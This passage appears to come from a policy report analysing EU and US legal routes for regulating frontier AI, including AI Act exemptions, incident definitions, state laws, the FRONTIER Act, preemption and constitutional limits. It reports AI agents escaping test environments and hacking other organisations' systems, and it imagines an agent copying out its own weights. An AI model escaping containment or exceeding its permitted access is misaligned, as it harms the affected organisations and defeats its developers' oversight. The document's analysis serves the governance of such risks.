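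The second exemption, which matters more for accidents, covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. This makes sense in a classic product law because a prototype lift in a workshop endangers only the people who work there. But an AI agent under test can affect people outside the lab if someone leaves it a way onto the internet.

The Commission is examining this boundary after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that talks were under way by 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily,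 but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first requests went to developers of the most advanced models and asked, among other things, whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, and people familiar with the matter expected proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for a breach.

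Some lawyers say the exemption covers these incidents because they happened during tests. The argument for letting the Commission act is that the incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The act partly supports this argument, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

Whether the act applies to a test may depend largely on whether the company had already released the model the agent was running on. If it had, the company can hardly claim that the test took place before the model reached the market. If it had not, the company can argue that the act did not yet apply, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. The testing exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an agent that reached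 the open internet by accident may not count as such testing, because the act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which suggests a planned trial.

The Commission could at least ask, because both companies already sell models in the EU. Kwon and Casper write that regulators otherwise face a circular problem. They need information to show that a company falls under the law, but they can demand it only from companies that do. A developer that had released nothing could have the same accident without having to answer the Commission.

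### What counts as a serious incident

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
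- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list works well for products, where the injury is usually the first sign of a fault. With frontier AI, the most useful warning may come before any harm. If an agent copies its own weights to an outside server and engineers delete the copy an hour later, nobody has died and no property has been damaged. A regulator would still learn more about the danger from that incident than from many minor accidents. It is less clear whether the list covers an agent that breaks into a company's computers, because a lawyer would have to argue that the intrusion seriously harmed property or led to a breach of people's rights.

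The Code of Practice goes further than the act. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying out its own weights, within five days. Kwon and Casper note that this promise covers a model's whole life, even if the developer never releases it. But the Code is voluntary, and a developer that has not signed it can rely on the act's narrower definition.

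At least one report has reached the Commission. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI filed it after its agents took over a German website that anyone could edit. The Commission did not say when OpenAI filed it, so outsiders cannot tell how promptly the company acted.

### Two ways to combine AI rules with product law

The act's Annex I lists, in two sections, existing safety laws for products that may contain AI. For products under Section A, including toys, lifts and medical devices, the product law and the act's high-risk rules apply together. For products under Section B, including aircraft, cars, trains and ships, nearly all the rules come from the product law. The act still classifies the AI as high-risk, but its detailed requirements apply to manufacturers only if the Commission writes them into rules under the product law.

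In 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B. To reduce the risk of a gap in the rules, they required the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, covering matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and incident reporting. These requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the act's own rules would have started for machinery.

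Supporters of adding AI duties to existing laws argue that one machine should not need two sets of paperwork. A maker of industrial robots already has to assess the risk of a robot arm hitting a worker, so a separate AI assessment of the arm's software would cover the same risk again. Machinery inspectors also know more about robot arms than an AI regulator does.

The argument against it is that some duties can be left out. The list of requirements to transfer does not include the act's duties on companies that use high-risk systems, such as having competent people oversee them, so factory owners would have to look to workplace safety law instead. The transfer also depends on the Commission writing the new rules on time, and the EU gave late standards and guidance as its reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the Commission is late again, only the machinery regulation's existing requirements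 will apply, which include an outside check for some safety components that use machine learning.

Adding AI duties to an existing law can easily leave gaps, as it did in aviation. The original AI Act required the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing certain aviation rules. In 2026 lawmakers found that this instruction did not cover everything they had intended, so they added it to seven more articles of the aviation law.

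### Will medical devices follow machinery?

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's two medical device regulations and moving them to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to AI medical devices, although the Commission could add specific rules later, according to *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law. This is weaker than the arrangement for machinery, where the Commission must write the rules by a deadline.

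Device makers support the move. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, their trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already show that it works clinically and monitor it after sale, so the association says a second procedure for the AI would repeat the work without adding a useful check. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, opposes the move. It warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations.

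Existing laws can suit some AI duties and new laws others. Medical device law already requires evidence that a cancer detector works, so repeating that requirement in an AI law would add nothing. Device law does less to ensure that the detector works equally well for patients of different ethnic origins, which the AI Act's rules on training data address more directly. Before moving AI duties into device law, careful lawmakers would compare the two laws duty by duty.

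In 2026 the EU kept medical devices under both the AI Act and its medical device rules, at least for now. Parliament had voted in March to move the devices to Section B. A specialist quoted by Medical Device Network welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". The Council wanted the two sets of rules to keep running in parallel, and its position prevailed in the May deal, according to MedTech Europe. The final law keeps medical devices in Section A but tells the Commission to identify, by August 2027, where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and to limit the AI Act's duties there without lowering protection overall.

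The question will return with the revision of the device regulations, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects to be the main forum for it. The Commission proposed the move and Parliament has already backed it once, so the Council is the main obstacle. Governments will hear from many local firms, since the European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. The sustainability reporting law also affected many such firms in every member state, and lawmakers cut it sharply.

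None of this affects the duties on frontier models. If a hospital device runs on a frontier model, the model's developer must still assess systemic risk, whichever section the device falls under. The machinery and device cases matter for frontier AI mainly because they show how much protection can depend on whether the Commission "shall" or "may" write the next set of rules.

### Amendments that fit

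US medical device law is a good example of a successful addition. Device makers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a pacemaker but is awkward for software that a company wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress used a year-end spending bill to add a section to the device statute that lets a maker submit a plan for future changes with its application. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

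The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks makers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will test them, and assess the benefits and risks. The plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might let the company retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The company could not use the plan to turn the software into a tumour detector, because that would be a new use.

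The amendment fit the rest of the law because the company, the agency and the concern for patient safety stayed the same. Congress changed only the trigger for a new review, because software had set it off too often. This approach would work less well for frontier models, because a plan can cover only the changes that a developer foresees, and new abilities can appear unexpectedly in training.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, also mainly changes the trigger. Its sponsors worried that Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in foreign data centres. The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's remote access to a restricted item.

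This fits export law well, since the worry is still that a foreign rival will benefit from American technology, and the department already decides who may receive it. The bill might also have given the June order to Anthropic a firmer basis, because restricted items can include software and technology as well as chips. The order would still not have been a good safety rule, because the bill does not require published findings about how dangerous a model is. Like the pending AI bills, this bill will lapse in early January unless the Senate passes it first.

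Both changes suited their laws because the regulated party, enforcer and definition of harm were already right for the problem. Export law comes close to suiting the protection of model weights from foreign spies, although it would need a duty to guard the weights as well as a ban on releasing them. None of the four frameworks comes close to suiting loss of control inside a developer's own laboratory. To add a duty on loss of control to product safety law, a legislature would have to reopen that law, write a new trigger, name a new regulated party, find an enforcer with different skills and redefine the harm.

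## Writing new laws for frontier AI in the United States

A stand-alone law can fit frontier AI better than older frameworks because its drafters don't have to build on another law. It may still be no less vulnerable to industry pressure. Several American states have written new AI laws since 2024, and Congress has drafted more, so there is now some evidence of where new laws lose provisions.

### What the states cut

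California made the first serious attempt at a frontier law. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down and to hire an outside auditor every year. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, several of which Anthropic had requested. The amendments removed a planned state agency for frontier models and largely stopped the attorney general from suing over careless practices before harm had occurred.

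The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when a small specialised model could be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but it's hard to say how much they influenced the veto, because several California Democrats in Congress had also opposed it and Newsom's point about small models was fair.

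Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and their 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require a way to shut them down. A July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

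SB 53, the law that survived, is easy to satisfy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI essay, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI complies by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in cursory and general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

The central rule of New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul then negotiated a rewrite that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

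Hochul had objected to the bill's vagueness, but the rewrite removed the "unreasonable risk" rule instead of defining the term more precisely. The replacement came largely from California, and Bullock describes the two states' transparency provisions as substantially identical. Matching California was a reasonable justification for the new wording, since developers can then prepare one framework for both states, but it also meant that New York adopted a text California had already cut down. New York did add some power for its Department of Financial Services to write rules.

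Illinois then passed the strongest of the three laws, which requires the yearly compliance audit that California had dropped. Bullock doubts that the audits will work well, because developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. The statute requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to define it or to license auditors.

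These bills were cut heavily, but none of the cuts removed a protection that people already had. The veto of SB 1047 left California law unchanged, whereas reopening an existing law can leave the public with less protection than before. States could also build on each other's work, as Illinois did.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it applied

A new law may itself need amending. In May 2024 Colorado enacted a law on AI used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It required companies that made or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

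In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Before the original duties applied to anyone, it replaced the law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and more business-friendly.

Colorado's law was not about frontier models, and it affected far more companies than SB 53 does. Banks, hospitals and employers across the state had reason to want changes, but the law went through much the same sequence as the EU's high-risk rules. The delay between passing a law and applying it gives opponents a second chance to fight it, whether the law is new or amended. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws are in that period until 1 January 2027.

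### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its 45 sections covered subjects including AI in schools and research computing. The part on frontier AI required safety frameworks, incident reports, outside verification and some whistleblower protection. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Trahan's office, the draft also authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and would have made it a regulator.

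In return, the draft would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the need for uniformity and preemption among the sponsors' main reasons for the draft.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan took out the frontier part, rewrote it and introduced it with four cosponsors as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte's office calls it a national, risk-based framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The narrower bill has less room for unrelated bargains. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment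 language to FRONTIER Act*). Other House members responded to the same incident with a separate "kill switch" bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led talks on the senators' own draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of its terms. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators were considering something close to the rule that Newsom had vetoed. The Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* also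 proposes a duty of care, though it covers foreseeable harm to users generally.

None of this has become law. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026). A day earlier, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer had led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Senate talks stalled later that month. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text (Targeted News Service).

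The timing suggests that Trahan is preparing for the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. The sponsors of H.R. 9925 will then have to reintroduce their bill. Trahan will be in the majority, Obernolte will be in the minority, and Cruz will lose his committee chair. Democrats will control which bills get a vote, which will give them more leverage on whistleblowers and state powers. They will still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably the signature of a president who wants state laws displaced. The bargain between federal duties and preemption will therefore probably remain, but on somewhat different terms.

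### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sorts developers into three tiers. It counts their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
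| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

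Training a model triggers the bill's requirements, so the bill avoids the main weakness of product law. A developer would have to report a model's escape even if it happened before release. Theft of a model's weights also counts as a critical incident even if no one is hurt, which closes the gap in California's definition.

The spending test covers companies that the state laws do not. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would have to publish a framework, although its revenue is far below the states' threshold of $500 million a year. But the bill requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing, because it used its models only for its own research, would stay in the lowest tier. It would not be audited, even though outsiders could not examine its models by using them.

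The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would spare small companies as training gets cheaper. Only Congress could lower a compute threshold that had become outdated.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies rather than individual models. A measure such as a company's spending on AI research and development would determine whether the rules apply to it. They argue that the computing power used in one training run is a poor guide to danger, because developers can improve a model by training it further or letting it compute for longer when it answers, and can use a large model to train a small one. Many of the dangers also come from the company as a whole, including how well it guards its secrets and what it lets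 its models do internally. A duty on the company covers all of this without anyone having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

An entity trigger would also spare a start-up that trains one large model on a modest budget. But a small company can release a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper. An entity trigger would miss it, and so would a compute trigger if the model were small enough. The FRONTIER Act combines the two triggers by requiring every company above the compute threshold to report and basing the heavier duties on company size. This gives regulators a little information about smaller developers, but a rich company that relied on many smaller training runs could stay outside the law.

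### Audits and verifiers

The yearly audit for large developers resembles the Illinois audit. An outside firm checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

The check on very large developers goes further, because the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. The Commerce Department would license these "independent verification organizations" after finding that they are independent of the AI industry and have adequate methods. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to be strict,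 which Illinois's auditors mostly lack.

The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This may allow more risk than it seems to. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster and is expected to bring $80 billion in benefits. A verifier who multiplied probability by damage would put the risk at $50 billion and pass the model. The bill directs verifiers to consider probability and magnitude but doesn't specify whether to give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

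When a verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. Bullock criticised the June draft because a developer who hired an auditor and opened its files might not have to act on the advice. The July bill partly fixes this by setting fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but it does not list a refusal to make the changes as a violation. The department is supposed to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the verifier thinks the danger is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

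The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but holding them to account would then depend largely on whether the department is willing to revoke licences.

### Emergency orders

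The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a power that no state law contains, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending danger of a catastrophe on the scale that California's law uses.

The process has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. A final order needs written findings and reasons, and expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes new findings.

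A developer that receives a provisional order on 1 March has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If it applies on the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or 45 days after it began, whichever comes first. If the secretary decides on 10 April, it lapses on 15 April, and the restriction ends unless the secretary has issued a final order by then. A final order issued on 14 April would last until 13 July.

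This process is much better than the one behind the export-control letter to Anthropic in June. The secretary must state what would end the order, inform Congress within three days and publish every final order. By default, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output, which a ban on one named model would not cover. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison.

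But the developer would have less protection in the first weeks than this list suggests, because courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June order lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary acting on equally thin evidence could keep a model offline for 45 days without a court deciding whether the evidence was good enough. Congress may reasonably accept that for a real emergency, since the harm from a judge mistakenly suspending the order might be irreversible, but the bill relies heavily on one official's good faith.

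### The only federal route

Section 8 would also make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law, the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers for that purpose unless that law expressly referred to Section 8. A developer could ask a court to declare any other restriction unenforceable.

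This is one of the most valuable parts of the bill for companies, because it replaces several vague powers with one that has deadlines and a burden of proof. But it would leave the government without a backup if that power were badly designed. If the 45 days ran out during a dispute over evidence, the secretary could not impose a second provisional order for the same reasons.

The exclusivity clause covers less than it appears to, because it depends on the government's reason for acting. An official who thought a model might enable a catastrophe in two years could not issue an emergency order, since the danger is not imminent. But the clause would not apply either, so officials could still improvise with the old powers, and the strict procedure would govern only the most urgent dangers. Officials could also say they were acting against foreign espionage, which is roughly how Lutnick justified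 the June letter. A court could then ask whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, but that is difficult to prove when the evidence is secret.

### What the states would give up

Under section 9, states may not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. "New" could mean obligations created after the act passes, which would leave today's state laws in place, or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors intend the wider meaning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a court would start from the text and might disagree.

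The July bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, which would have displaced state laws on any kind of AI development. States could still protect children, apply general laws on fraud or negligence, and regulate companies that use AI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties. But the July clause has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

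The bill would block more state rules than it replaces with federal ones, in two ways. First, section 9 covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. If a company trained a small model that was very good at designing viruses, the federal law would not require it to report anything, and no state could require it to publish an assessment of the danger. Newsom had this kind of model in mind when he vetoed SB 1047.

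Second, the federal duties would start later than the preemption. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, but the preemption in section 9 has no delayed start. On the sponsors' reading, California could no longer enforce its framework duty once the act became law, up to a year before the federal duty began. The licensed verifiers would start work even later.

The FRONTIER Act is most likely to preempt the mildest state rules, those on disclosure, audits and incident reports. On the face of the text, a state ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one in the original RAISE Act, would survive. So would state rules against punishing whistleblowers, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has none of its own.

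*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a confidential report on a critical safety incident, but criticizes the lack of protection against being fired for doing so. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* goes a little too far in objecting that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting a violation of the new rules. The June draft had a whistleblower section, which *Congress moves at tech pace* considers the best-thought-out part of the draft because it covered the whole industry and had no expiry date. Bullock thought it added little, since it protected only people who reported a breach of federal law, which state law already does. It would not have covered someone who reported a very dangerous model whose developer had broken no law.

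### Is preemption worth the price?

The White House wants one national rule. In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump argued that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. According to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, the administration's 2026 framework for Congress also sought to avoid a patchwork of state laws while protecting minors.

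The argument that state laws create a patchwork is stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety. An employer that uses hiring software in 30 states could face 30 definitions of discrimination, but frontier developers face three statutes with almost the same text. They can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. Better arguments for a national frontier law are that a catastrophe would not stop at a state border and that state officials don't have access to the intelligence they would need to judge whether a model could help build a weapon.

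Bullock makes this second kind of argument, although he opposed the June draft. He argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, the federal government will have to regulate it, because no state has comparable staff or authority. Agencies cannot build the expertise to do this in a few days or months, so they should start now. Federal rules could also make transparency more meaningful by setting minimum contents for frameworks like xAI's. If Congress does nothing, officials will keep improvising, as they did in June.

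He objected to the preemption clause. No existing law uses its phrase "specifically regulating", and courts tend to look at what a state law does rather than what it is called. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. By the same logic, a state rule about chatbots and children could be struck down if a company could comply only by changing how it trains its models. Bullock thought that the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law against developing AI to make child abuse material. Above all, it would have blocked the stronger laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so the country might be stuck with a framework designed for the models of 2026. He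 judged the draft worse than nothing as written, but worth fixing.

He said he would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules only on subjects where it imposes a real federal duty. The FRONTIER Act moved a long way toward this within weeks. By that standard, its remaining faults are its treatment of small models, the gap before the federal duties begin, and the lack of an end date. The sponsors could fix all three by changing the wording, without abandoning the bargain.

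Other critics object to the bargain itself. Democrats on a House AI commission said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Opponents can also question whether the Commerce Department would be a good enforcer. It would write the rules, license the verifiers and issue the orders, and Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety. If the department wrote weak rules, California could not make up for them. The July bill adds to this problem by dropping the June draft's $100 million a year and providing only for fees to cover the cost of registration. Bullock replies that a later administration could still use the statute, as could this one after a frightening incident. That is a persuasive defence of the new federal powers, but it doesn't justify giving up the state laws.

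The choice between writing a new law and reopening an existing one is therefore closer than it first appears. A new state law puts nothing at risk where no law exists, but a federal law that limits what states can require reopens every state law on the same subject, without a vote in any state. On paper, the FRONTIER Act would strengthen the rules for the largest developers, since no state requires a licensed verifier or has the power to stop a model. It would weaken protection around smaller models and prevent states from making up the difference.

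### Constitutional challenges

Courts could strike down any of these laws, and the developers can afford good lawyers. Opponents of state laws, including the Trump administration, argue that they burden commerce between states. California has a fairly strong answer, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld its ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A law that applies equally to local and outside companies can survive even if it changes what companies do elsewhere.

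Free speech challenges are a greater danger, and they threaten federal laws as well. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework compels it to speak. Courts usually accept rules that make sellers state plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of rules that make companies speak on contested subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Musk's social network, in its challenge to a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that whether AI might escape human control is just as contested.

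A government could reply that the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and only has to describe its procedures truthfully. That defence gets weaker as the rules get stricter. If the Commerce Department used its power to demand particular contents, xAI could no longer publish a vague framework and would have a stronger claim that the government was compelling its speech. Confidential incident reports are easier to defend because the company sends them only to the regulator.

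The FRONTIER Act could also face a constitutional challenge over its new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The Constitution requires the president to nominate the most senior officials and the Senate to confirm them, while Congress may let department heads appoint "inferior" officers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by a department head had too much power, because no superior could review their decisions. The bill gives the commerce secretary the final say on emergency orders, which should protect those orders. It does not mention any review of the under secretary's rules and licences, so a developer could challenge those in court. The remedy might be mild, since in the patent case the Court kept the judges and let the head of the agency review their rulings.

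A developer could also claim that an emergency order issued without a prior hearing denies it due process. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a mining law that let inspectors close dangerous sites before any hearing, so such orders can be constitutional. But that law required an answer to requests for temporary relief within five days, while the FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for a decision. The bill expressly leaves courts free to hear constitutional claims, so a judge could consider the due process claim while the order was still in force.

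Losing such a case would matter more for a federal law than for a state one. Courts usually strike down the unconstitutional part of a statute and keep the rest, and the FRONTIER Act does not make its bar on state laws conditional on the federal duties surviving. A court could therefore strike down the duty to publish safety frameworks and leave the states unable to impose their own. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review.

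## Choosing a route and safeguards for each frontier duty

If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's duty to publish safety frameworks, the bill's bar on similar state laws would probably survive. One more sentence in the bill could prevent that. Lawmakers have tried many clauses of this kind in older safety laws, with mixed results. No clause can stop a later legislature from changing the law, but good drafting can keep delay or agency decisions from weakening it, and can determine who loses when nobody acts.

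### Floors and clauses that preserve other laws

Federal medical privacy rules, which are based on a 1996 statute called HIPAA, override contrary state laws except those that protect patients more strictly. For example, if a state requires written consent before a clinic shares HIV test results, that rule still applies.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets states regulate any workplace hazard for which no federal standard is in effect. A frontier AI law on this model would displace a state's rule on incident reports only once a federal reporting duty took effect, and the state could enforce its rule again if a court suspended the federal one. This is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock said he would accept.

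Clauses that preserve other laws can fail if they are too general. The 1966 car safety statute provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. But in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled, 5 to 4, that Alexis Geier could not sue Honda for leaving an airbag out of her car, because her claim conflicted with a federal plan to phase in several kinds of restraint. Drafters who want federal law to set only a minimum should therefore add that a stricter state rule conflicts with it only if a company cannot obey both.

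The EU's AI Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI, apart from rules that favour workers. If the EU weakened a frontier duty, France or Spain could not restore it through national law, so reopening the act is riskier than amending a law that sets only minimum standards.

### Bans on backsliding

In the United States, Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, which Congress added in 1987, generally forbids regulators to loosen pollution limits when they renew a factory's or sewage plant's permit to discharge into rivers. The exceptions include major alterations to the plant, new information and technical mistakes in the old permit. Section 193 of the Clean Air Act, from 1990, lets officials change controls that were already in force in areas with dirty air only if the replacement cuts emissions at least as much.

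Such clauses can be effective. In 2006 a federal appeals court relied on a related part of the Clean Air Act to stop the EPA from dropping several smog controls as it moved to a new standard. But they restrain agencies, not Congress, and they depend on having something to measure. Officials can measure tonnes of a pollutant, but nobody can yet say whether one test for dangerous biological knowledge protects the public as well as another.

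For frontier AI, a ban on backsliding would suit a law's numerical parts, such as reporting deadlines and coverage thresholds. It could also apply to developers. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer weaken its own safety framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. A rule like Section 402(o) would allow this only for listed reasons. But a developer that cannot take back a promise has a reason to promise less, so the rule would work only if frameworks also had required minimum contents.

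### Defaults for when officials are late

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the EPA, which had been slow to regulate hazardous waste. The amendments it passed that year set deadlines for the agency to decide how companies must treat each group of wastes before burying them. If the EPA missed the final deadline, in May 1990, companies could no longer bury any wastes it had not yet ruled on. These provisions, which lawyers called "hammers", gave the waste industry a reason to want the rules on time. The EPA issued the last set on the day of the deadline.

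For some of the earlier dates, Congress had set a softer default that let companies go on burying untreated waste if they certified that they had no practical alternative. The EPA put off many of those wastes until the final deadline. Moving quickly also led to mistakes in the 1990 rule, and a court later threw out parts of it for letting companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them properly.

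The FRONTIER Act has a gap that a hammer, a default rule that takes effect if an agency fails to act, could close. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the Commerce Department first licensing one with room for a client. The department must write its licensing rules within 180 days, but the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline and no deadline for granting a licence. FAI (the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the bill) points out that if the department never granted one, the largest developers would face only the yearly compliance audit, which does not need a licensed firm.

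Under one possible default, if the department has licensed nobody after 18 months, each of these developers would have to hire an outside assessor that meets minimum conditions in the statute. Forbidding them to release new models would probably be too strict, because legislators will not let a default take effect if companies cannot tolerate it. The EU's August 2026 date for its high-risk rules acted as an unintentionally strict default. Companies would have had to comply without standards, so lawmakers moved the date.

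### Fixed dates, reviews and expiry

A duty can start on a fixed date only if companies can comply without waiting for someone else to publish a document. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 without an official standard, because developers can follow the Code of Practice or demonstrate compliance in another way.

Fixed deadlines can be postponed and still make companies invest. In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut two of the main exhaust pollutants by 90% by the 1975 model year, before anyone knew how to do it. The EPA and Congress postponed the full limits several times, into the early 1980s, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

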